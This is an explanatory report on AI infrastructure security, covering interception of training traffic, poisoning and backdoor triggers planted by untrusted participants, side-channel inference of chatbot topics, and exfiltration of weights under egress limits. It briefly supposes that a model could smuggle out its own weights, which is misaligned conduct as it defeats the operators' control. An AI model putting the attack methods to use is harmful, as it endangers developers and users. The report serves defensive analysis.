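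The criminals who took over Ray clusters had enough access to read any model stored there, although copying a very large one out would be a separate problem. Frontier developers are less likely to leave a training cluster open to the internet, but they need the same kinds of schedulers and message-passing software inside their networks. An intruder with a stolen password could try the same attacks there.

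## What changes when training is spread over several sites or the open internet?

Inside one data centre, an eavesdropper has to get past the guards or break into a machine. When a training run covers several sites, its gradients and weights also travel through hundreds of kilometres of cable that nobody can watch all the time. Some projects train over the ordinary internet on strangers' computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these two developments, which raise different security problems. A company that links its own sites has to keep outsiders off the cable, but an open project can't shut outsiders out because their computers do the training.

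### Why developers join data centres

Electricity is the main reason to spread training over several sites. A rack of up to 72 GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), so 300,000 GPUs would need nearly 600 megawatts. All of that power turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons the company built its second Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, several states from the first in Wisconsin.

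Microsoft has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre between its sites, some laid recently and the rest repurposed from cable it bought years earlier. The industry usually counts each strand in a cable separately, so the actual routes are probably much shorter. The research group Epoch AI examined a far more scattered design in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* It concluded that it is technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over sites near 23 existing gas power plants, connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network.

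Training can be split between distant sites with little loss of speed. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96% of the speed it got from a similar number of GPUs in one data centre. The GPUs at each site can add up their gradients locally, so only one total per site crosses the long link, and much of the transfer can happen while the GPUs are still calculating. At two bytes per parameter, each total for this model would be 680 gigabytes, which would take 6.8 seconds to send over a link carrying 800 gigabits per second.

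KT, a South Korean telecoms company, now sells such links between AI data centres at up to 800 gigabits a second, eight times its previous maximum, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. *Training over 50km 800GE Links with PTX Routers* (Shokarev, 2025) reports all-reduce tests at the same speed over 50 kilometres, using Juniper's routers. SemiAnalysis' *Multi Datacenter Training* describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are closer together, about 15 miles (24 kilometres) apart.

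### Is private fibre safe?

Operators can respond to Guo and Tomlinson's warning about interception by saying that they own the fibre and encrypt what they send over it, but owning the fibre gives little protection by itself.

A long cable can be tapped in many places. Light fades as it travels, so the signal has to be amplified along the way. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) models a line with an amplifier every 80 kilometres. At that spacing, a 1,000-kilometre cable would need about a dozen, typically in small equipment buildings along the route. Inside a data centre, gradients may travel over hundreds of cables, but between two sites the combined gradient has to follow one route or a few. Someone who recorded both directions of an unencrypted link would have the whole combined gradient.

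The American and British taps on Google's and Yahoo's private links, revealed in 2013, are the best evidence that this attack is practical. The Washington Post reported that the agencies' access depended on an unnamed telecoms company, so they did not have to break into Google's or Yahoo's buildings. In response, Google sped up encryption work it had already started, and Yahoo finished encrypting the traffic between its data centres by the end of March 2014. Microsoft promised in December 2013 to do the same by the end of 2014.

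Microsoft doesn't mention encryption in its two articles about its AI network. But according to its Azure cloud documentation, it uses MACsec encryption on customers' traffic between data centres wherever that traffic leaves physical boundaries Microsoft controls. If the AI network follows the same rule, anyone tapping the fibre should get only unreadable data. That would largely address the warning about interception, although outsiders can't check that every span of the network is encrypted.

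### What link encryption hides

MACsec, which protects each cable separately, encrypts nearly everything in a packet except the hardware addresses at the front, so an observer on the cable can't see which servers are communicating or what protocol they are using.

IPsec can protect traffic along the whole path between two sites. A gateway at one site encrypts each packet, including its original addresses, and wraps it in a new packet addressed to the gateway at the other site, so the traffic can safely cross equipment that belongs to someone else.

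Encrypting the link does not normally hide how much data crosses it or when. An encrypted packet is longer than the original by a small, predictable amount, and it leaves at almost the same moment as the original would have. Training traffic is regular, so an observer can learn about the model from the size and timing of the bursts. Suppose two sites each send 140 gigabytes per burst. An observer who guesses that the sites use two bytes per number could conclude that the model has about 70 billion parameters. The interval between bursts shows how fast training is going, and a long gap may mean that something has broken.

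A competitor might like to know these things, but they reveal much less than the weights would. Operators could hide the traffic pattern by sending dummy data during idle periods, which is fairly cheap on fibre they already own. Traffic from other jobs on the same link would also blur the pattern.

### Intruders at the carrier or another site

Some developers will rent links from a telecoms company, and states have broken into such companies. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, widely known as Salt Typhoon, had compromised several telecoms companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. In August 2025 American and allied agencies said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had altered carriers' main routers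 to keep long-term access. China denies involvement.

The evidence about data-centre operators is weaker. The news site Nextgov reported in June 2025 that US officials thought Salt Typhoon had probably also got into Digital Realty, one of the largest operators. No public report appears to connect any of these intrusions with AI training traffic, but an intruder on a carrier's router would be well placed to copy that traffic. If the carrier provides the encryption, its equipment holds the keys, and the intruder may also be able to read the traffic. A developer that rents a line should therefore encrypt the data on its own equipment before sending it.

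Link encryption does not stop an intruder who is already inside one of the sites. Microsoft describes its network as an extension of the scale-up and scale-out networks in each data centre. This is useful for training, but it may also let someone who takes over a server in one state send packets to servers in another. Unless the operator filters traffic where it enters each building, the forged RDMA packets that Taranov and colleagues demonstrated between neighbouring machines might then work between sites, and an attacker could use the least secure site to get into all the others.

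### Training with fewer exchanges

Most sites don't have a dedicated 800-gigabit link between them. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes training possible on much slower connections. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, summarise how it works:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone, on its own text, for H steps.
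2. Each site subtracts its new weights from its old ones to get its pseudo-gradient.
3. The sites average their pseudo-gradients.
4. They use the average to update the shared weights, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds, and begin again.

When sites exchange updates only once every H local steps, their average traffic falls by a factor of H. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is trained at four sites. In a ring all-reduce, each site sends 2 × 3/4 × 140 = 210 gigabytes per exchange. If a step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange gradients after every step, each site needs to send 168 gigabits a second. With 500 local steps between exchanges, the same 210 gigabytes is spread over 5,000 seconds, and the average drops to 0.34 gigabits a second. Sending each number in four bits instead of 16 reduces the average to 0.08 gigabits a second.

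The exchanges still come in bursts. On a 5-gigabit-per-second connection, the 210 gigabytes would take 336 seconds to send, making each round 6.7% longer if the GPUs had to wait. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues.

Longer gaps between exchanges tend to make the model somewhat worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) tested a small language model on two machines and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 34.1 with an exchange at every step, 35.4 with one every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. Going from 128 to 512 steps cut the total traffic from 94 gigabytes to 23.6. The loss of quality isn't consistent, since with four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging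 at every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) still treats it as the method's central limitation.

Google has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, with 2 to 5 gigabits a second between them, using a newer version in which the sites don't wait for one another. Each site sends fragments to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and returns the result. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also gives simulated figures for eight data centres, where the required bandwidth falls from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84.

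In ordinary DiLoCo the sites exchange changes to the weights, but in Decoupled DiLoCo they send the weights themselves. Douillard, Rush and colleagues split the model into 24 fragments and sent one at every step, so someone who recorded an unencrypted link for 24 steps would have a complete copy of the model, with some parts a few steps older than others. The central program is also a sensitive target, because each site overwrites its weights with the fragments it receives from that program. Traffic of a few gigabits a second is easy to encrypt, even on ordinary hardware.

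Infrequent updates still need protection against tampering. Reddy simulated DiLoCo with a compact format in which every 32 numbers share a scale, a value that sets how large they all are. An error rate of one in a million among the scale bits ended the training run of a 70-million-parameter language model, while errors in 1% of the other bits did no measurable harm early in training. This result comes from a single run of a very small model. The errors were random, but an attacker could presumably do the same damage by changing a few chosen bits.

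Authentication would greatly reduce this danger. If the receiver rejects altered data, the worst outcome is a missing update, which training can tolerate. In a test on a tiny model, Reddy found that missing 10% of the rounds raised the final error by only about 2.4%.

### The largest runs over the internet

Without methods like these, training a large model over the internet would take too long to be practical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years with the simplest form of data parallelism.

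*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed run, which trained the model of the same name on 1.1 trillion tokens with unvetted volunteers. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join, a requirement that excluded hobbyists with home computers. A cryptocurrency network called Bittensor rewarded participants for useful work. At least 70 contributed in total, with an average of 16.9 in each round.

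Each participant trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. It sent only one in 64 of the values in its pseudo-gradient, rounded to two bits, and kept the rest to add to later updates. This shrank each update from 288 gigabytes, at four bytes per number, to about 2 gigabytes.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Who could join | Score on MMLU |
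|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, for comparison | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta only, in its own data centres | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B matches a good model from 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. That is an achievement for an open project, but the model is still far behind the best current ones.

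Larger projects have begun. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that four machines trained a 176-billion-parameter model over the internet in a demonstration, though this was much less than a full training run. In *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, greyAll published the random starting weights for a planned 110-billion-parameter model.

Import AI (2026) relays Epoch's estimate that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less computation than Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. Decentralised runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. That seems unlikely, because somebody would have to gather a very large number of GPUs outside the big companies. For now, decentralised training is more relevant to what open projects can do than to the security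 of the best models.

### What strangers can see

In data parallelism, every participant needs a replica of the model, so the organisers can't keep the weights secret from them. Lidin and colleagues had no reason to try, because they released the model for anyone to download. A company that wanted to protect its weights could instead use pipeline parallelism, so that each participant held only some of the layers, but one person might join under several names and collect the rest. Confidential computing might also keep participants from reading the model, provided that it could withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

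Participants can see one another's updates. In the Covenant run, they uploaded them to cloud storage that everyone else could read. An update may reveal something about the text used to compute it. *DAGER* (Petrov et al., 2024) showed that an attacker who has a language model and a gradient can sometimes recover the training text exactly, in batches of up to 128 passages.

Recovering training text from a Covenant update would be much harder. Each update combined 30 steps and about 12 million tokens, and most of its values were missing. The text also came mostly from the public web, so there was little to hide. The risk matters more when, for example, several hospitals train a model together on patients' records. Such groups may use little text for each update, which makes recovery easier.

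### What strangers can change

A dishonest participant can also send a harmful update. If the organisers simply average the updates, a single harmful one can determine the result. Suppose there are 20 participants, the 19 honest updates add up to S, and the attacker wants the average to be D. The attacker sends 20D − S, which makes the average exactly D. To do this, the attacker must see the other updates first, but one who can't see them could still outweigh them with a huge update.

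Lidin and colleagues limited this by rescaling the updates relative to the median size. A single attacker among 20 participants then has the same weight as each of the others. The attacker's influence may still exceed one-twentieth, because honest updates partly cancel out. If 19 honest updates of equal size pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be about 4.4 times as long as one of them, so the attacker's update would be 23% as long as the honest total.

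A checking program called Gauntlet also chose which updates to use. It measured how well the model predicted a small sample of text before and after applying an update, and ranked participants by the improvement. To catch participants who copied others, it assigned each one particular text to train on and gave a negative score if their update helped more with other text. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9, though it left some out only because all 20 places were taken.

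The benchmark scores show that open participation did not ruin the model. They are weaker evidence that nobody planted a hidden behaviour, because an update can improve ordinary predictions and also teach the model to respond to a secret phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that 250 malicious documents could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A Covenant participant's 12 million tokens per round could easily have included 250 such documents. But that study trained its models in the normal way, and the trigger might not survive compression and averaging with 19 honest updates.

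Tests with deliberate attackers have used much smaller models. In the *SENTINEL* experiments, checks on the workers' messages preserved accuracy when 37.5% of the workers were malicious. This suggests that such checks can help against attacks that damage the model, but accuracy is again a poor test for a hidden trigger.

Some projects give each stranger even more control. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition from June to August 2026 in which participants repeatedly retrained the best model so far and submitted the full model. A new version replaced the old one if it was reliably better at predicting text, which happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts. The winner of a round therefore chose every weight in the model, with no averaging to dilute their changes. A participant who made real improvements could have hidden a trigger among them, and later participants would have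 started from the altered weights.

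## What can an eavesdropper learn from encrypted conversations with a model?

Chatbot conversations travel across the open internet. TLS encryption stops anyone watching the connection from reading them, but researchers have shown that the size and timing of the packets can reveal what a conversation is about.

### What TLS hides

A TLS connection starts with a handshake between the user's device and the server:

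1. They agree on which encryption methods to use.
2. The server proves its identity with a certificate.
3. They agree on a secret key through public-key cryptography, which lets two parties do this even while someone is watching.
4. They use that key to encrypt everything they send afterwards, usually with a fast method such as AES-GCM.

An eavesdropper can see the network addresses at both ends of the connection, because routers use them to deliver the packets, and usually the name of the service. They can't read the prompt, the reply or the user's account details. An employer could therefore tell that someone in the office is using ChatGPT, and when, but not what they are asking.

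The observer can also see how much data passes, as on an encrypted link between data centres. AES-GCM doesn't pad messages to a standard length, so the size of each encrypted message reveals the size of the original, as McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak*.

The length of a single email or document gives little away. A streamed reply gives away more because it consists of many short messages.

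### Why streaming matters

Most services stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The observer then sees a series of lengths instead of a single total.

Suppose someone asks whether something is against the law, and the model replies "Yes, it is illegal." The service sends each token in its own packet, and each packet adds 100 bytes of overhead. A word's token includes any space before it.

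| Token | Yes | , | it | is | illegal | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Packet size in bytes | 103 | 101 | 103 | 103 | 108 | 101 |

An observer who knows the overhead can subtract it to recover the lengths in the middle row. Those lengths fit both "Yes, it is illegal." and "Yes, he is correct." A reply of several hundred tokens is much less ambiguous, because far fewer sensible texts match every length. Models tend to answer similar questions in similar words, so replies on the same topic often produce similar sequences of lengths.

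In 2024, Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky demonstrated an attack that infers a model's replies from encrypted traffic. They worked out the length of each token from the packet sizes, then trained a language model to write plausible sentences with the same sequence of lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and identified the topic of 55%. Cloudflare responded in March 2024 by adding text of random length to each token its AI services streamed.

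### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to identify conversations on one chosen topic instead of reconstructing the text. This is easier, and it can work even when a service groups several tokens into each message.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and asked each model every version 100 times. For comparison, they also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora once each, for a total of up to 21,716 conversations per model. They added extra spaces to the questions so that no two were identical and the service couldn't reuse a stored answer. They recorded the encrypted replies with standard packet-capture software and kept only the size of each message and the time since the previous one.

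They did this for 28 models and trained classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort things into groups. The classifiers had to recognise the money-laundering conversations. 20 of the 100 versions were kept back for testing, so the classifiers were tested on questions they had never seen.

McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Flagging more conversations usually raises recall but lowers precision. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would have scored about 50% in this test.

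McDonald and Bar Or say the classifiers scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their results table shows only 13 at 98% or more. Packet sizes were usually enough. For Mistral Large, the classifiers scored 100% using sizes alone and at most 64% using timing alone. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's two Nova models (71% and 78%).

The leak also depends on how a company serves the model. GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% on OpenAI's own service and 93.4% on Microsoft's.

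### Finding one conversation in 10,000

In real traffic, very few people would ask about the chosen topic, so false alarms could outnumber correct detections even at a low false alarm rate. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. They calculated that an attacker could identify 20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms for 17 models, and 50% for eight of those models.

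| Model and provider | Tokens per message | AUPRC | Projected precision at 20% recall | Projected precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.9% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 93.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
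| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

These projections are fragile. The sudden drop from 100% to 10.5% is what a single false alarm would cause if the test contained about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm in 2,343 is equivalent to 4.27 in 10,000. At 50% recall, the attacker would find half a target conversation, on average, for every 10,000 others, so the precision would be:

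0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%

A test of that size can't establish that precision is 100%, even with no false alarms. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 13 in 10,000, which would reduce precision at 20% recall to about 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading the projections conservatively.

The experiment favoured the attacker in other ways. All the target questions were short and closely related, whereas a government looking for political dissent would have to recognise a much wider range of conversations. Real users' connections are also less regular than those of a machine in a cloud data centre.

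However, a determined attacker could do better than the researchers did. They collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, and their classifiers improved with more training data. An internet provider can also watch the same customer for months. One flagged conversation may be a false alarm, but several from the same person would be much stronger evidence. The finding that packet patterns reveal something about a conversation's topic is therefore more convincing than the claim of perfect precision.

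### What the timing reveals

Grouping tokens or disguising their lengths doesn't remove the clues in their timing. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. Several tokens can be sent together when the draft is right, but after a wrong token the main model discards the rest of the draft, which slows the reply. Predictable text therefore tends to arrive faster than surprising text.

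Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the summaries of two papers on this effect. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell particular messages apart or infer the user's language. They also recovered phone and credit card numbers from messages on open-source systems, but the attacker had to interfere actively instead of just watching.

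*When Speculation Spills Secrets* describes a test in which an observer had to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, where random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Across four methods of drafting tokens, the observer was right 78% to 100% of the time when the model's word selection was fairly predictable. When it was more random, accuracy ranged from 24% to almost 100%, depending on the method. Identifying an arbitrary prompt would be much harder, because the observer would not have a complete list of the possibilities.

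Total response time can also help an eavesdropper estimate how many tokens a response contains. McDonald and Bar Or describe research in which the number of tokens in a translation revealed which language the user had asked for. They also describe an attack that needs no access to the victim's connection. Services sometimes reuse stored calculations when two prompts begin the same way, so another customer can send guesses at the victim's prompt and see which ones get an unusually quick answer.

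### Does an eavesdropper get the text?

Usually an eavesdropper can learn only the topic of a conversation, and only if they chose that topic in advance and trained a classifier to detect it. None of these attacks gives access to the model's weights, and most reveal little about the exact wording of a prompt. An attacker who learns that someone asked about money laundering doesn't learn why they asked or what details they gave. Exposing the topic could still be dangerous in a country where asking about a banned subject is enough to attract attention.

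The 2024 attack recovered text, and some researchers are trying to do so again despite the newer defences. *NetEcho* (2025) describes an attempt to reconstruct whole conversations. Models generate tokens at fairly steady intervals, so an attacker can use the timing to estimate how many tokens a packet contains, then use the packet's size to estimate the tokens' lengths.

AI agents may leak more than chatbots because they make many requests during one task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (September 2026) published recorded traffic from ordinary conversations and from groups of agents working together. They could infer which model was answering, the general category of a prompt and the task a group of agents was doing. Traffic from one agent was enough to infer the group's task. Rewording the prompts made the model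 harder to identify but did not prevent it.

### Defences and what they cost

A service could hide nearly everything by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, even when it had no text to send. This would use a lot of extra data and slow the replies, so providers have looked for methods with less overhead. McDonald and Bar Or tested three of these on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

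| Defence | How it works | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Grouping tokens | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small bursts |
| Dummy packets | Sends fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

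The researchers measured padding on Microsoft's live service and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. They did not test random delays. They cite earlier work suggesting that delays protect less well than sending packets at a constant rate but add less overhead. Delays would disguise the timing of packets but not their sizes.

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. It also adds little delay. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, waiting for five of them delays the first words by less than a tenth of a second. But grouping doesn't guarantee safety. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Plus already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the attack's AUPRC against it was still 99.1%.

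A fall of four or five percentage points can matter a great deal when the attacker is looking for rare conversations. In the earlier projections, the attack on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini had an AUPRC of 93.4%, and about 98 of every 100 conversations flagged at 20% recall would have been false alarms. This helps explain why Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk to its service now that it uses padding. However, the company was judging its own defence, and against the classifiers available in 2025.

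McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add random text to their streamed replies. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens, probably to send fewer messages rather than for privacy. Some providers declined to make changes and several never replied. The published results predate these fixes and cover models that are now old, so they don't show how much today's services leak.

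Users can turn off streaming where the service allows it, so that an observer sees only the total length of the reply and how long it took. The user then has to wait for the whole answer, which takes 10 seconds for 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second. Microsoft also suggests using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another company's server. This hides the destination from the local network and mixes the conversation with the user's other traffic, but an observer may still be able to see the packets' sizes and timing.

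### Recording traffic to decrypt later

These attacks all work without breaking the encryption. An attacker who could break it would get the full conversation, including prompts and any uploaded documents.

The handshake is the most vulnerable part. AES and similar methods are generally considered safe against known quantum attacks. But the public-key methods that the handshake uses to produce their keys, mainly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. No such computer exists yet, but an eavesdropper can record the handshake and the conversation now and work out the key when one is built.

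TLS normally creates a new temporary key for each connection, so someone who steals a server's permanent key can't use it to read old conversations. Temporary keys don't protect a recorded conversation from an attacker who can solve the mathematics of the handshake, because the recording contains everything needed to work out the key.

Conversations take little space to store. A million prompts of 32,768 tokens each would take up about 150 gigabytes, plus overhead, whereas recording a fully used 800-gigabit link between data centres would take 8,640 terabytes a day. Conversations may also keep their value longer than model weights. A model is often out of date within a year or two, while a medical or legal conversation can remain sensitive for decades.

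Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later with quantum computers. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. NIST has approved one such method, ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys. Many connections use ML-KEM together with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both.

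### The December 2026 discoveries

Until recently, people worried about recorded traffic mainly because of quantum computers. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had found problems in some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies said the problems did not pose an immediate and widespread threat.

In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software fix won't remove them, and services will have to replace the affected methods.

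The companies did not name those methods or say how, or exactly when, they found the weaknesses. Johnson (2026) reported on 6 December, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries break the methods completely or only make them weaker than expected.

The companies say NIST's post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. This caused some confusion because on 30 November Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind those standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, explains that the two sets of findings are separate and that outside cryptographers found the lattice research interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use. NIST said it remained confident in its new standards.

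Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on 3 December that the undisclosed discovery is new and valid and affects algorithms in current use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said there was no immediate threat. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and expected it to remain a matter for national security. That is only partly reassuring for users of AI services, because states are the attackers best able to record internet traffic on a large scale.

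Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. The NSA published a list of methods that operators should look for in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from this list that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and long RSA keys, so the list could look the same even if nobody had found a new attack. Soghoian notes that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he trusts that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, is broken, although cryptographers can call a curve broken even when the attack is still impractical.

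If Valsorda is right, the discovery affects conversations with AI models, because TLS connections often use a 256-bit curve to agree on a key. Someone who knew the attack and had the resources to run it might be able to read recorded conversations without a quantum computer. Connections that also used ML-KEM should still be safe. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Both ends of a connection have to support it, so older business software that connects to a model may take longer to change than an ordinary browser.

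Governments had expected the change to take years. In October 2026, NIST planned to allow the older public-key methods until 2035, with earlier targets for federal agencies of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for digital signatures, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). NIST has since said it will shorten this timetable. The NCSC has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

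Valsorda advises replacing the key exchange first, because an attacker can store any conversation that still relies on an older method, and upgrading later can't protect those recordings. Post-quantum encryption also doesn't hide the sizes and timing of the packets in a streamed reply. Someone who has recorded them can analyse them again with better classifiers, even if nobody ever breaks the encryption.

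## Can a model's weights be smuggled out, and do limits on outbound data help?

Someone who breaks into a server that runs a model still has to get the weights out of the data centre. This step, called exfiltration, is difficult because the weights are far larger than what the server normally sends. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which takes up 3.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. They assume an average user receives about 10 pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes, so the weights are as large as one day's replies to 120 million users.

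An operator can exploit this difference with an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave in a given time. If the cap only just covers customers' replies, a thief has to send the weights slowly, which gives the operator longer to notice. The limit still works after the thief has taken over the server, as long as separate equipment enforces it. It works the same way if the thief is the model itself, a possibility that Anthropic lists in its February 2026 risk report.

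### How long would a theft take?

Brown and colleagues assume that the thief can already read the weights on a server but can't carry a disk out of the building. The operator inspects outgoing traffic and lets through only normal-looking replies, so the thief has to hide the weights in replies to accounts they control. The number of days this takes is:

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

M is the size of the model and c is the factor by which the thief compresses it. E is the amount of data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of that data that can carry stolen weights without looking wrong. (Brown and colleagues print M × c above the line, which works only because they write 32-fold compression as 1/32.)

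If the operator has a probability p of detecting the theft on any one day, the chance that the thief finishes undetected is:

(1 − p)^T

Brown and colleagues imagine a service with 100 million daily users. They suppose the thief could control up to 0.2% of the accounts, or 200,000, without arousing suspicion. They set s at no more than 0.1 and p at 0.1%. With s at 0.1, sending the uncompressed weights in text replies would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years, with a 0.25% chance of success. Compressing the weights 32-fold would cut the time to 188 days and raise the chance to 83%.

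Images, sound and video need far more data than text, so a service that sends them has to allow much more outbound traffic. The same estimates then give much shorter times:

| What an average user receives each day | Data per user | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
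| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

An egress limit is close to useless in the last row. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers, with only a narrow connection to the machines that send images and speech to users. A thief on the language model's servers could then send data out no faster than the text rate. This would not protect the weights of the image or video model, which needs a faster connection.

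These times are rough estimates. The value of p is a guess, and the calculation keeps it fixed however fast the thief sends data, although a faster theft should be easier to spot. The calculation also ignores the computing power needed to compress the weights on the server, which the operator might notice. Both simplifications make theft look easier than it probably is.

### How far can a thief compress the weights?

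Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can accept a copy that works badly at first and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this would allow, using two small models and the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
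| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

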